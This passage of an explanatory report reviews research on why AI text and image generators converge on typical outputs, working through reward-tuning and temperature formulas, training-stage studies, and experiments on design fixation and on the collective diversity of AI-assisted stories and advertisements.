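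$$\pi^*(y)\propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where *R* is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the base model.

Suppose raters give the centred headline a reward of 1 and the other two layouts 0, and β is 0.5. The headline's weight becomes 0.5 × e², about 3.69, while the others stay at 0.3 and 0.2. Dividing each weight by the total of 4.19 gives probabilities of about 0.88, 0.07 and 0.05. With β at 0.25, the headline's probability would be about 0.98. A modest difference in reward becomes a large difference in probability. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that tuning narrows the output even when it works perfectly, because the narrow distribution is the optimum.

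*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure to the goal of maximising average reward. The penalty only limits that pressure. Without the penalty, a model would get the highest average reward by always giving the café the centred headline.

Raters might reward the common layout because it is familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this with text in *Verbalized Sampling*. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that had equal ratings for correctness, and measured how typical each answer was by the probability a base model gave it. The more typical answers scored higher for helpfulness, and this held for both base models tested. Equally correct answers can still differ in quality, though, and some of the typical ones may also have been clearer.

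They then added this bias to the formula. If the reward includes α times the logarithm of the base probability, and the answers are otherwise equally good, the tuned probabilities are proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{\gamma},\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

When α equals β, γ is 2, so each probability is squared and rescaled. The probabilities of the café layouts become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, although the raters see no difference in quality between the layouts.

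Companies also use language models instead of people as judges. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but hardly increases its preference for predictable writing when it judges. This makes it less likely that each new judge will favor clichés more than the last.

### What temperature can undo

Temperature, *T*, changes the probabilities when the program draws an answer:

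$$p_i'=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the program squares the probabilities to get 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, then divides each by their total, 0.38. The result is again about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. A bias towards typical answers can therefore have the same effect as a lower temperature, but the company builds the bias into the model.

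| | Centred headline | Split screen | Printed menu | Effective number of layouts | Chance that two cafés get the same layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 2.3 | 50% |
| Reward tuning, β = 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 1.6 | 78% |

Raising the temperature does not easily undo reward tuning. At a temperature of 2, the tuned model would still choose the centred headline 66% of the time. Because temperature affects every word fragment, raising it also makes broken code and nonsense more likely. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites earlier research that linked higher temperatures more to incoherence than to novelty.

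Many users can't change the temperature setting. When Parikh requested a temperature of 0, which should produce nearly identical answers every time, 47 of 105 models varied as much as before. Those 47 included every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on.

### Which stage is to blame

The usual explanation is post-training. Robert Kirk and colleagues reported in 2024 that tuning on human feedback made a model's answers less varied, both to a single request and across different requests. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied 13 versions of Olmo 3, a small open model whose developers publish a copy after each training stage. They drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks.

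One version, trained on examples written by just two other AI models, lost 62% of the base model's variety of meaning in supervised fine-tuning and little afterwards. A version trained on examples from more sources lost 38% at that stage and another 23 points in preference tuning. Versions that went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93% of that variety, but they got far fewer answers right.

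In story writing, the effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6 after tuning, although the vocabulary became more varied. A judging model preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Some of the lost variety had consisted of errors. Reduced variety among correct answers accounted for less than a tenth of the loss on one programming test, but 83% on a test of following instructions.

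*The Alignment Tax* (2026) compares three stages of the Zephyr model on 200 questions and identifies preference tuning as the main cause of similar answers. The share of questions for which all ten answers fell into a single group rose from 0% to 1.5% (three questions) after supervised fine-tuning and to 4% (eight questions) after preference tuning. But the two kinds of tuning reduced the average number of different answers, the steadier measure, by about the same amount.

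Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that the sameness comes from the base model and that post-training reveals and amplifies it. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about a thousand examples. Thirty were metaphors that taught it the form "X is a Y", none about the five topics they tested. The tuned model still favoured one image for four of the five topics.

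The researchers then added one metaphor per topic to the model's training data. When the metaphor used the model's existing favourite image, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of answers. When it used the sixth most common image, the share was 1% to 12%. Food images never became common. After training on a metaphor that compared time to a sandwich, the model most often compared time to a river, in 48% of answers.

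Fortier and colleagues also found these habits in base models, which had no post-training. When they gave Llama only the opening of a sentence about time, it compared time to things as varied as a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, it used a river 87% of the time, and two other base models used a thief 85% and 76% of the time.

The experiments are good evidence that base models already contain strong favourites, but the claim that fine-tuning can't introduce new ones is overstated. Five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor were enough to teach it, and commercial training sets contain millions of examples. The cheerful greeting may also have worked because the base models' training text already included chatbot conversations, in which case some of the habits came from the post-training of earlier models.

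Fortier and colleagues suggest that the sameness may come from the training objectives, but they did not test this by changing the objective, nor did they analyse the training text. The likelihood objective alone reproduces the variety in the data, so their results are explained at least as well by training text that already favours rivers.

Parikh's data helps reconcile the two sides. For each category, he took the models' six or so most common answers and checked which one a base model gave the highest probability. That answer was also the most common overall in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance, and supervised fine-tuning did not raise that share. In the largest model he tested this way, fine-tuning did make the top answer much more frequent. So the top answers mostly came from the base model, and post-training made them more frequent. In the café example, the centred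 headline is the most likely choice both before and after tuning, but its probability rises from 0.5 to 0.88.

*Serendipity* is an exception. The base version of that model never gave it in 199 attempts at picking a word, but after supervised fine-tuning it was the most common answer, at 14%. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning then reduced its share to 2%.

| Study and model | Measure | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning | After reinforcement learning |
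|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Tülu 3 70B | Distinctiveness of poems | 45.4% | 20.8% | 10.8% | – |
| Karouzos and colleagues, Olmo 3 7B, two teacher models | Variety kept | 100% | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Karouzos and colleagues, Olmo 3 7B, more sources | Variety kept | 100% | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| *The Alignment Tax*, Zephyr 7B | Different answers out of ten | 9.3 | 8.6 | 8.0 | – |
| Parikh, OLMo 3.1 32B | Share matching the most common answer of 105 models | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |

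Which training stage appears more harmful can also depend on whether the loss is measured in points or as a proportion. In the poems, supervised fine-tuning removed 24.6 points of distinctiveness and preference tuning removed 10, but each stage roughly halved the distinctiveness it started with.

These figures each describe a single model. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) measured the distance between models in two post-training pipelines. The distance fell from 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.172 after preference tuning, then only to 0.164 after reinforcement learning. Preference tuning may therefore contribute more to similarity between models than to similarity among one model's outputs.

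These studies all used text. Rusia and colleagues tested interface designs, but only from finished models, so their benchmark can't show at which stage of training an interface default appears.

### Remedies in training and in use

If narrow examples are to blame, collecting examples from more sources should help. Karouzos and colleagues recommend this and warn against copying from only one or two teacher models. In their own data, however, the version with more sources kept no more variety in the end than the version with two teachers. Broader examples only delayed the loss, which then happened during preference tuning.

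Changing the reward addresses the problem more directly. GX-Chen and colleagues propose giving extra reward to good answers that the base model rarely produces. If all three café layouts are equally good and β is 0.5, an extra 0.26 for the split screen and 0.46 for the printed menu would give each layout a one-in-three chance. They report more variety without a loss of quality, both in language models and in a model that designs molecules. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse* proposes dividing each reward by the answer's current probability, so that each answer's final probability is proportional to its reward. With rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.8, the three layouts would settle at about 37%, 33% and 30%, whereas maximising the average reward without a penalty would leave only the first. Both methods need a reward that scores good unusual layouts highly, so they do little for a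 layout that raters mark down for being unfamiliar.

In a talk summarised in *Human-AI Co-Creativity* (Singla, Ravichander and colleagues, 2026), John Joon Young Chung described a related method in which a model learns more from rare, high-quality examples.

Only developers can use these remedies. Karouzos and colleagues conclude, much as the Hivemind study did, that changes at the time of use can't solve the problem alone. But they tested only one such change, switching off the model's written reasoning, which recovered almost no variety. They did not test different prompts.

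Zhang and colleagues wrote a prompt that asks for five answers with a probability for each, and can also tell the model to choose only answers with a probability below 10%. When they asked a model directly for stories beginning "Without a goodbye", three examples all opened with a woman called Elara vanishing and her side of the bed cold. With the new prompt, one story was about an email from a friend, another about the last star going out and a third about a DJ who collapsed. On the Tülu poems, the prompt raised the preference-tuned model's distinctiveness from 10.8% to about 30%, two-thirds of the base model's level.

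People also rated the new prompt's output as more varied. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), they gave pairs of poems 2.39 with the new prompt and 1.90 with the ordinary one. For jokes the scores were 3.01 and 1.83, but asking for a list of jokes scored 2.93, so the probabilities added little there. A designer could try the same prompt on layouts or brand names, though Zhang and colleagues tested neither, and the models they used date from 2025 or earlier.

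*Seeing the Hivemind* (Khan and Wester, 2026) describes a system that changes how a model picks each word. It generates 12 ordinary answers, penalises the phrases that recur in them, and steers away from words that are also likely under a smaller model. Users set the strength with a slider. Variety of meaning rose by 85% to 167%, and 11 of 16 participants said they would use the strongest setting for several kinds of task, compared with 3 for ordinary output. Without extra controls on fluency, though, the text became incoherent. The method also needs the model's internal probabilities, so users of a closed chatbot can't apply it themselves.

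### Image generators and the taste of the average rater

An image generator typically starts from random noise and removes it step by step until it has a picture that fits the prompt. Developers can also tune the generator on ratings of how attractive its pictures are, and the formula for reward tuning then applies to styles. Suppose 40% of a generator's pictures have a glossy, dramatically lit finish, 35% a flat graphic one and 25% a pencil-drawn one. Raters score these finishes 6.5, 6.0 and 5.5 out of ten on average. With β at 0.25, the optimal mix is 89% glossy, 10% flat and 1% pencil. The pencil drawings would almost disappear even if a third of the raters liked them best.

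Ratings of beauty could also make pictures of different subjects more alike. A rater who doesn't see the prompt rewards the same finish in a picture for a bakery as in one for a law firm. Someone who compared only the bakery pictures might see plenty of variety in the bread and miss that the law firm's pictures had the same lighting.

There is less evidence of this for images than for text. Singla and colleagues list 14 workshop papers on making generative models more creative, and only one mentions aesthetic reward in its title. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026) found a related bias in the automatic scores that measure how well a picture fits its prompt. These scores can favour a typical picture over one that fits better. The study's human judges were told to ignore how common or attractive a picture was. Using such a score as a reward would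 probably push a generator towards typical pictures, but the paper did not test generators tuned this way.

Developers could protect the less popular styles by having raters compare each picture only with others in the same style, such as one pencil drawing with another. The generator could then improve within each style without losing any of them.

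## Image generators on their own and in designers' hands

An image generator's tendencies matter less if someone throws away the ordinary pictures and keeps the unusual ones. An experiment without this person helps show how much they contribute.

### A loop that no one steers

Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, connected an image generator and a model that describes pictures in a loop. The generator, Stable Diffusion XL, drew a picture from a sentence. The other model, LLaVA, described the picture "in vivid, artistic terms" in at most 50 words, and that description became the generator's next prompt. Each run repeated the loop 100 times. Nobody selected or rejected pictures, or reminded the models of the original sentence.

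The researchers made the starting sentences as varied as they could. A language model wrote short scenes, and a program repeatedly replaced the least unusual one until it had 100 that were very different from one another. The researchers ran all 100 at seven temperature settings for the describing model, from 0.1 to 1.3, for a total of 700 runs.

One run began with a prime minister poring over papers about a fragile peace deal. The first picture showed what might be a politician in front of a newspaper. Later ones showed people reading in a library, then the library's architecture, then a luxurious room, which finally turned red. The researchers grouped the last descriptions from all 700 runs and found 12 motifs, which they call "visual elevator music". These include lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors, city streets at night and country villages.

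Raising the temperature, which adds randomness, made the description change more from one round to the next (an average distance of about 0.22 at the highest temperatures, against 0.13 at the lowest), but the runs still ended on the same kinds of picture. At every setting, the last description was 0.85 to 0.87 away from the starting sentence. The 100 starting sentences were about 0.90 apart, so a run's last description was almost as different from its starting sentence as two unrelated sentences are from each other.

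A simplified model shows why randomness may not help. Suppose that in each round an unusual picture has a chance *a* of turning into a stock motif, and a stock motif has a chance *b* of turning back into something unusual. The share of runs showing a stock motif then settles at

$$\frac{a}{a+b}$$

If *a* is 5% and *b* is 0.5%, that share is 91%. If both chances double, the share stays at 91%, but the runs reach it sooner. Randomness would help only if it raised *b* by a larger proportion than *a*.

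The count of 12 motifs depends partly on the method. The grouping software found between 14 and 20 groups at each single temperature but only 12 when the researchers pooled all the runs, and a whole collection can't contain fewer kinds of picture than one part of it. The 12 motifs also include sport, food and animals, which is a fair amount of variety for results that the paper's abstract calls "nearly identical". The paper doesn't give a similar count for the 100 starting sentences, which would have been a useful baseline.

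The set-up may also have encouraged the drift, because a model limited to 50 words and told to be vivid and artistic will probably drop odd details and add atmosphere. Hintze and colleagues accept that the word limit may have strengthened the effect. They tried longer descriptions but found that similarity scores for long and short texts are not comparable. They also point out that stories drift towards familiar forms when people pass them along a chain, as the psychologist Frederic Bartlett showed in 1932. Without human chains that started from the same sentences, nobody can say whether the models drift further than people do.

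Hintze and colleagues repeated the experiment with 16 pairings of four generators and four describing models, 40 runs each, and again ended up with clusters of similar pictures. The choice of describing model accounted for 13.6% of the variation in how much the description changed per round, and the choice of generator for 0.2%, so much of the drift seems to depend on how a model describes a picture. They suspect that the motifs come from stock and tourist photographs in the training data, though they did not test this. Tuning on ratings of beauty could have a similar effect.

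### Sketching after seeing an example

Design fixation is attachment to an example one has already seen. A designer who sees an electric bus may spend the next hour on electric vehicles and never think of bicycles. *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an image generator helps people overcome fixation.

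In one experiment, 60 people, mostly students with some experience of visual design, had 20 minutes to sketch as many characters as they could for a kind and caring chatbot. Everyone first saw the same example, a robot with 14 distinctive features. Twenty people then worked without support, 20 could search Google Images, and 20 could use Midjourney V4, the current version in May 2023.

Two raters counted how many of the robot's 14 features each sketch repeated. According to the researchers' statistical model, a typical sketch repeated about 24% of them without support, 33% with Google Images and 35% with Midjourney. The raters also sorted all 277 sketches into 83 groups. A person's variety score depended on how many groups her sketches fell into, and a sketch was original if few other people had one in the same group. The same kind of model gives the chance that each tool made things worse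 than no support:

| Outcome | Google Images | Midjourney |
|---|---|---|
| More fixation on the example | 98% | 99% |
| Fewer ideas | 98% | 76% |
| Less variety | 92% | 86% |
| Less originality | 80% | 97% |

Midjourney very likely lowered originality, but only by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, from about 0.86. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call this drop negligible, although their abstract lists lower originality among the main findings. The Midjourney group made 92 sketches, or 4.6 each, which was also the average for all 60 people. Those who used Midjourney spent part of their 20 minutes writing prompts and waiting for pictures, and after allowing for that time, the researchers found no sign that it reduced the number of ideas.

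The evidence on fixation is much stronger, but it is not specific to AI. *FocusGen* (2026), which proposes a tool to widen designers' exploration, repeats the common summary of earlier research that AI image generators increase fixation compared with traditional sources of inspiration. In the experiment comparing Midjourney and Google Images, the two differed by about two percentage points, and each was at least nine points worse than no support. Looking at pictures in the middle of the task seems to have caused most of the harm.

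The Midjourney users' prompts help explain why. They averaged 3.5 words, 44% of them reused a word from the brief, and 57% contained "robot", "chatbot" or "chatbox". As a result, 44% of the 468 images showed humanoid robots similar to the example. When the images a person had just seen shared more features with the example, that person's sketches tended to as well (a correlation of 0.56). One participant said, "I would just kind of copy it and then tweak it a little bit".

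People can also fixate on the generator's pictures instead of the example. One participant typed "goddess", saw women's faces and drew three sketches that closely resembled them. Her sketches had little in common with the example robot, so the fixation score did not reflect the copying. Another participant began with prompts such as "dragon", moved on to an Einstein-themed robot and ended with an abstract figure unlike anything in the example. Both used the same tool, so the effect depends partly on what a person asks for.

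In *Innovating with Generative AI*, De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026) describe how careless use can deepen fixation. The model gives typical ideas, and reading them makes it harder for people to recall the less typical ideas they would otherwise have had. Telling people to think more broadly hardly helps, according to research cited in the paper, although the same kind of instruction makes a language model's ideas more varied. De Freitas and colleagues suggest showing designers AI-made variants of a successful design instead of the original. The variants keep its motifs and composition but change how these look, so designers can learn from the design with less surface detail to copy.

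### Advertisements with and without a generator

An experiment at the University of Washington found nearly the opposite of what the complaint that AI work is generic would predict. For *Creativity in the Age of AI*, Fu, Han and colleagues (2024) asked 36 people to design social media advertisements for a research lab's new website. Each person worked for 25 minutes with ChatGPT's image generator and 25 minutes without AI, in random order. Without AI, they used programs such as Photoshop, Figma or Canva and could search for stock pictures. With AI, they could still use other software to correct the lettering or cut out part of an image.

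This produced 105 usable advertisements, 53 with AI and 52 without. Five members of the lab rated all of them without knowing which had been made with AI. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave the AI-supported work 3.91 for creativity and the rest 3.46, making the AI-supported score 13% higher. For unconventionality the scores were 4.26 and 3.46, a difference of 23%. They saw no significant difference in usefulness, visual appeal or fit with the lab's identity.

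The 2026 version, published at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, is a new analysis of the same 105 advertisements. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling of Usefulness and Novelty*, changed the following:

| | 2024 preprint | 2026 conference paper |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Five "experts" | The same five, now called "clients", and 155 online volunteers |
| Participants | "Designers" | Mostly "novice designers" |
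| Image model | DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 3 |
| Visual appeal | No significant difference | Better with AI according to the volunteers, no significant difference according to the clients |

The new title moves the emphasis from creativity to the gap between novelty and usefulness, but the preprint's abstract already reported that gap. The change of model is probably a correction, since DALL-E 3 was the first version built into ChatGPT. The new labels for people matter more. The raters were researchers from the lab with backgrounds in design and technology, so "clients" describes them better. The participants came mainly from a college community, so the experiment shows what AI does for beginners.

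The volunteers agreed with the clients that the AI-supported work was more creative and more unconventional. AI made no difference to whether they said they would click on an advertisement, which was the measure of usefulness. This null result is fairly precise. On the scale of the statistical model, the effect on creativity was 0.90 and the effect on usefulness was 0.00, give or take about 0.2. The preprint described a plan to run the advertisements on social media and count real clicks, but the 2026 paper leaves that to future research. When the 36 participants were asked for their best design, 17 picked one made with AI and 19 picked one made without it.

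The clients' comments suggest why novelty didn't make the advertisements more useful. They liked the bright colours and eye-catching compositions, but found some designs too busy and some text illegible. Raters judged unconventionality by agreeing or disagreeing with the statement "This design is weird", so a strange hand or a frame at an impossible angle would count as unconventional. Part of the higher score may therefore reflect mistakes that newer generators make less often.

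The creativity ratings are still good evidence against the claim that each piece of AI-supported work looks generic. But the comparison was with beginners' work, some of which was generic. One client complained that the advertisements made without AI overused stock pictures of white human hands with white robot hands.

### Range, selection and single pieces

All three results can be true because they measure different things. Suppose a designer working without an image generator sketches five ideas for a chatbot's avatar: a cat, a tree, a cloud, a robot and a grandmother. All are drawn plainly, and a client gives each 3 out of 7 for creativity. With a generator, she produces five inventive robots, and each gets a 4. An experiment like Fu's would record the higher ratings, and one like Wadinambiarachchi's would record the narrower range of ideas.

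The clients saw all 105 advertisements in random order, so they had some chance to tire of a repeated style, yet they rated the AI-supported ones as more creative. But nobody asked them to compare advertisements with one another. Fu and colleagues noticed recurring bright colours and complex compositions, which they describe as hints of a converging "AI style", but they did not measure how alike the 53 AI-supported advertisements were. They could do so without another session by computing the average distinctiveness of those 53 and of the other 52.

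The two experiments with people also used the generator differently. The students in Melbourne saw a robot that was easy to copy, then looked at the generator's pictures and drew by hand. Fu's participants saw sample advertisements on another topic, then put the generator's pictures into the finished work.

Selection explains much of the contrast with Hintze's loop, in which every picture went forward, good or bad. A person who generates ten pictures can submit only the best one. If the quality of the pictures follows a bell curve and she can recognise the best, her choice will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average.

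Choosing which pictures to keep would also slow the drift toward stock motifs. In the simplified model, an unusual picture had a 5% chance per round of becoming a stock motif, so about 9% of runs would show something unusual after 100 rounds. If someone noticed nine out of ten of these changes and asked for another picture each time, the chance would fall to 0.5%, and about 68% of runs would show something unusual. This person has to notice when the picture has become ordinary, but doesn't have to draw anything. Noticing is harder for a beginner, and harder still for someone who has grown attached to what the generator showed her.

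A person also remembers the brief. The loop didn't carry its starting sentence past the first picture, so nothing pulled it back towards the prime minister. Models working without people can do well when they have a task to return to. *AI-AI co-creation outperforms human pairs in creative tasks* (2026) analysed 1,212 solutions to three standard creativity tasks. Pairs of AI agents scored higher for creativity than pairs of people on all three tasks, and a single AI did so on two. Those scores measure how creative the solutions were, so they don't conflict with the finding that a loop's pictures drift towards a few motifs.

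### What newer generators change

All three experiments used models that are now several generations old: Stable Diffusion XL with LLaVA, Midjourney V4 and DALL-E 3. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiments directly with 2026 generators, but several similar studies have used newer models or working professionals.

*Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) ran shorter loops in which models repeatedly described a picture and redrew it from the description. Some loops started from pictures of people showing different emotions. From the second round onwards, the similarity between one picture and the next was generally above 0.75. Such loops therefore settle quickly, but this measure can't show whether loops with different starting points end with similar pictures.

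*The Image Reconstruction Game* (2026) had one model describe and another draw over several turns to reproduce a target picture. Gemini 3.1's pictures came closer to the target over time. With GPT-Image-1.5, further turns brought no gain or made the pictures worse, and when it was paired with GPT-5.2, they ended further from the target in roughly a third of cases. Models with a fixed target therefore do not always drift, but using a newer generator does not rule drift out.

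Experienced designers may also get more from a generator than students do. In *When Designers Sweat*, Cavallin and Spagnol (2026) watched 16 professionals spend an hour designing a hand blender with the AI tools they normally used. Some worked fluently with the tools, some got stuck and some adapted, and difficulties in working with the tools were linked to the quality of the final design. All 16 already used AI regularly and thought it relevant to design, and none did the task without it. The study can therefore show that how professionals use the tools matters, but not whether the tools narrow their ideas.

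An image generator's average creativity score can hide differences in taste. When Hopkins and colleagues had professionals rate single advertising images, one reviewer compared a picture by Flux-2-Pro to luxury fashion photography and another thought it looked cheap.

*DesignTaste* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to an up-to-date test of originality. The researchers wrote 403 briefs from recent award-winning posters, packaging, books and other work, leaving out how the originals looked. Six current image generators, including GPT-Image-2.5 and Nano Banana Pro, each made one picture per brief. An AI judge then scored the pictures and the originals without being told which were which. All six generators scored lower than the award winners for originality, both on posters and on the other work.

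Only one generator, ArtArk, beat the prizewinners on the overall score, and it shares its name with the account that hosts the benchmark's code, so the benchmark's makers may have an interest in it. The result also depends entirely on one model's originality ratings. The designer, the client and a jury had already selected each prizewinning poster over others, while each generator's first and only picture went straight to the judge. Fu's beginners chose what to submit, and their AI-supported work was compared only with other beginners' work. To test what a current generator adds for a professional, researchers would have to let designers reject as many pictures as they like before the judging.

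## How one person's gain can narrow a whole field's output

Fu and colleagues had people rate advertisements one at a time and did not measure how alike the advertisements were. The best-known experiment to measure both creativity and similarity used short stories.

### Better stories, more alike

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people in the UK to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. Of them, 95 worked alone, 100 could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and 98 could ask for up to five. They could not paste the AI's ideas into their stories. Another 600 people then rated six stories each before learning which writers had used AI.

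Access to five ideas raised a story's rating by 8.1% for novelty and 9.0% for usefulness, which meant whether it suited its readers and could become a book. Access to one idea raised the ratings by 5.4% and 3.7% respectively. Before writing, each person took a creativity test that involved listing ten unrelated words. With five ideas, the novelty of low scorers' stories rose by 10.7%, to the level of the high scorers' stories, whose ratings hardly changed.

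The stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser measured how close each story's embedding was to the average of the others in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Access to one idea raised this similarity by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. These increases are small, roughly a tenth of the 8.1-point gap between the most and least typical stories by people who wrote alone. The comparison is rough because that gap depends on the two most extreme stories.

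The set-up could have pushed the result in either direction. Every idea came from the same one-sentence prompt, which the writers could not change. People who write their own prompts might get more varied ideas. But people can normally paste whole paragraphs of AI text into their stories, which would make the stories more alike.

Doshi and Hauser compare the situation to a social dilemma, in which each person gains by doing something that hurts the group when everybody does it. Their experiment gives better evidence of the individual gain than of the harm to the group. Each writer had a reason to use AI, but the similarity between the stories didn't hurt any of the writers. Whether writers or designers face a real dilemma depends on whether sameness harms them.

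### Does the result hold up?

*Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) treats the pattern as well established. It cites Moon and colleagues, who found that human essays added about two to eight times as much variety as GPT-4's, but that result concerns the model's own output, not the work of people using it. The paper's other example fits better, since Anderson, Shah and Kreminski found that ideas people generated with ChatGPT clustered more closely than ideas from people working without it.

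*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 28 studies with 8,214 participants. It reports results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups relative to the spread among individuals. People with AI scored 0.27 higher for creativity than people without it, a small effect by the usual conventions, but the variety of their ideas was 0.86 lower, a large one.

The figure for variety is much less secure than one based on all 28 studies would be, because it comes from only six results in four studies. Two of those results come from Doshi and Hauser's experiment, and one of the four studies seems to compare people's stories with stories by 60 models, rather than people with and without AI. The six results differ widely, and leaving out the most extreme one reduces the loss to 0.66. The estimate still showed a loss whichever result Holzner and colleagues removed,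 but all of the evidence concerns text.

The pooled gain in creativity came from laypeople, whose gain was 0.65. The gain for academics and business professionals was close to zero, with wide margins of error. If the same is true in design, experienced designers lose less than beginners do by not using generative AI.

Most of these experiments paid people the same whatever they wrote. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, tested whether this matters. In one trial, 200 people wrote a short story, and in another, 400 people wrote a pitch for a digital camera. In each trial, half the people could use GPT-5 Mini as they liked. Within each half, some competed for a bonus for the most original work, while the others could earn one by meeting a quality standard.

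Most people with AI asked it for a complete draft at least once (91% for stories, 83% for pitches). The drafts were very similar, and many stories opened with "I woke up". People then rewrote them, which recovered much of the lost variety. Those who competed on originality copied less of the AI's text and produced more varied work than those paid for quality. The difference was clear for pitches, but in the smaller story trial it could have been due to chance. Even those competing on originality produced less varied work than people writing without AI. Participants with more AI experience relied more on its suggestions and produced more similar work, so practice may not solve the problem.

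The result matters for designers because some clients pay for originality. Designers with such clients have more reason to rewrite a generated draft than designers paid by the page.

### Variety depends on which steps people keep

*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026) varied how people and AI divided the work. Participants either explained a strange event, such as stars vanishing one by one, or wrote a story of three to five sentences around three given words. The study collected about 50 answers for each combination of task and way of working, 4,400 in all.

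Variety fell most when people copied the AI's answer. It fell less when people edited an AI draft or gave the AI their own draft to finish. When the AI supplied only ideas and people wrote the answer themselves, explanations were more varied than those of people working alone, but stories were slightly less varied.

In one version, answers came from five different models, each told to adopt a persona such as a crime-novel enthusiast from Washington. This restored much of the lost variety, especially where people copied the AI's answer. The personas helped more than mixing models did, particularly for stories.

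These results rely on embeddings, so the researchers also asked three people to sort answers into groups that expressed the same idea. They did this for 20 answers at a time from a separate collection, on two of the strange events:

| How people produced the 20 answers | Average number of different ideas |
|---|---|
| People working alone | 7.5 |
| Copied from one model | 1.8 |
| Copied from several models with personas | 7.2 |
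| Written by people from one model's ideas | 7.7 |
| Written by people from several models' ideas | 8.5 |

The human counts closely tracked the embedding scores. Ten batches of answers are too few to confirm small differences, such as 7.5 versus 7.7, but the drop to 1.8 is unmistakable.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, split story writing into steps. One participant or AI agent planned a story and the next wrote it. Two rounds of review and revision followed, each by a new participant or agent. The researchers compared all-human chains, all-AI chains, and AI chains in which people took over one kind of step. In total, 333 people contributed to the 427 stories, which other people rated for creativity from 1 to 7.

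Stories from all-AI chains scored higher for creativity than those from all-human chains (5.10 against 4.35) but lower for variety (0.19 against 0.53). Two AI chains given the same prompt both wrote about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for a lost daughter. AI revisers mostly reworded or elaborated the text they received, while people more often cut or changed parts of the plot.

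Where people took over one kind of step, the variety of the final stories was:

- 0.40 when people revised;
- 0.36 when people planned;
- 0.28 when people wrote the first draft;
- 0.21 when people only reviewed.

The AI ignored most of the reviewers' advice. It also edited out much of what people put into a first draft, though more of a human plan remained after the later steps. Human revision preserved the most variety, partly because no AI changed the text afterwards. But two people revised each of those stories, while only one person planned each of the others, so the comparison slightly favours revision.

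Li and colleagues recommend human planning because it kept creativity near the level of all-AI chains, whereas human revision lowered the average to 4.54. But with about 24 chains for each arrangement, creativity scores for human planning and human revision did not differ reliably. All the AI steps also used GPT-4 Turbo, an old model.

Both studies support keeping people in charge of the finished work, and Li's also supports keeping them in charge of the plan. Some designers already work in these ways. Most of the designers Tajarmakan and Hojjati Emami surveyed did not use AI in the final phase, and Begin Studio's designer comes up with the ideas herself. Neither Li's study nor the other one tested visual design, where a finished generated image may be harder to rework than a paragraph.

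### How fast variety falls as more people use AI

Nguyen and colleagues also worked out how a group's variety changes with the share of people who use AI. If we pick two people's answers at random and the share of users is *x*, both people worked alone with probability (1 − *x*)², both used AI with probability *x*², and otherwise one did and the other did not. The average distance between two answers is therefore

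$$D(x)=(1-x)^2D_H+2x(1-x)D_{HA}+x^2D_A$$

where *D*_H is the distance between two answers by people working alone, *D*_A the distance between two answers made with AI, and *D*_HA the distance between one of each.

We can set *D*_H to 1. In the collection that people sorted by hand, copied answers from one model were about a third as varied as human ones, so *D*_A is about 0.33. If an AI answer differs from a human answer as much as two human answers differ from each other, *D*_HA is also 1, and the formula reduces to 1 − 0.67*x*². Variety then falls to 0.97 when a fifth of people copy the AI, 0.83 when half do, 0.57 when four-fifths do, and 0.33 when everyone does.

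Nguyen and colleagues checked one point on such a curve. They offered 50 new volunteers a finished AI answer, and half accepted it. The group's variety was 84% of that of people working alone.

The first fifth of people to adopt the tool remove 3 points of variety out of 100, and the last fifth remove 24. Anyone looking for evidence of homogenisation could therefore find little at low adoption, even if the field narrows quickly later. Even a minority of abstainers preserves a lot of variety. A field where a fifth abstain keeps 57 points, compared with 33 for a field with no abstainers.

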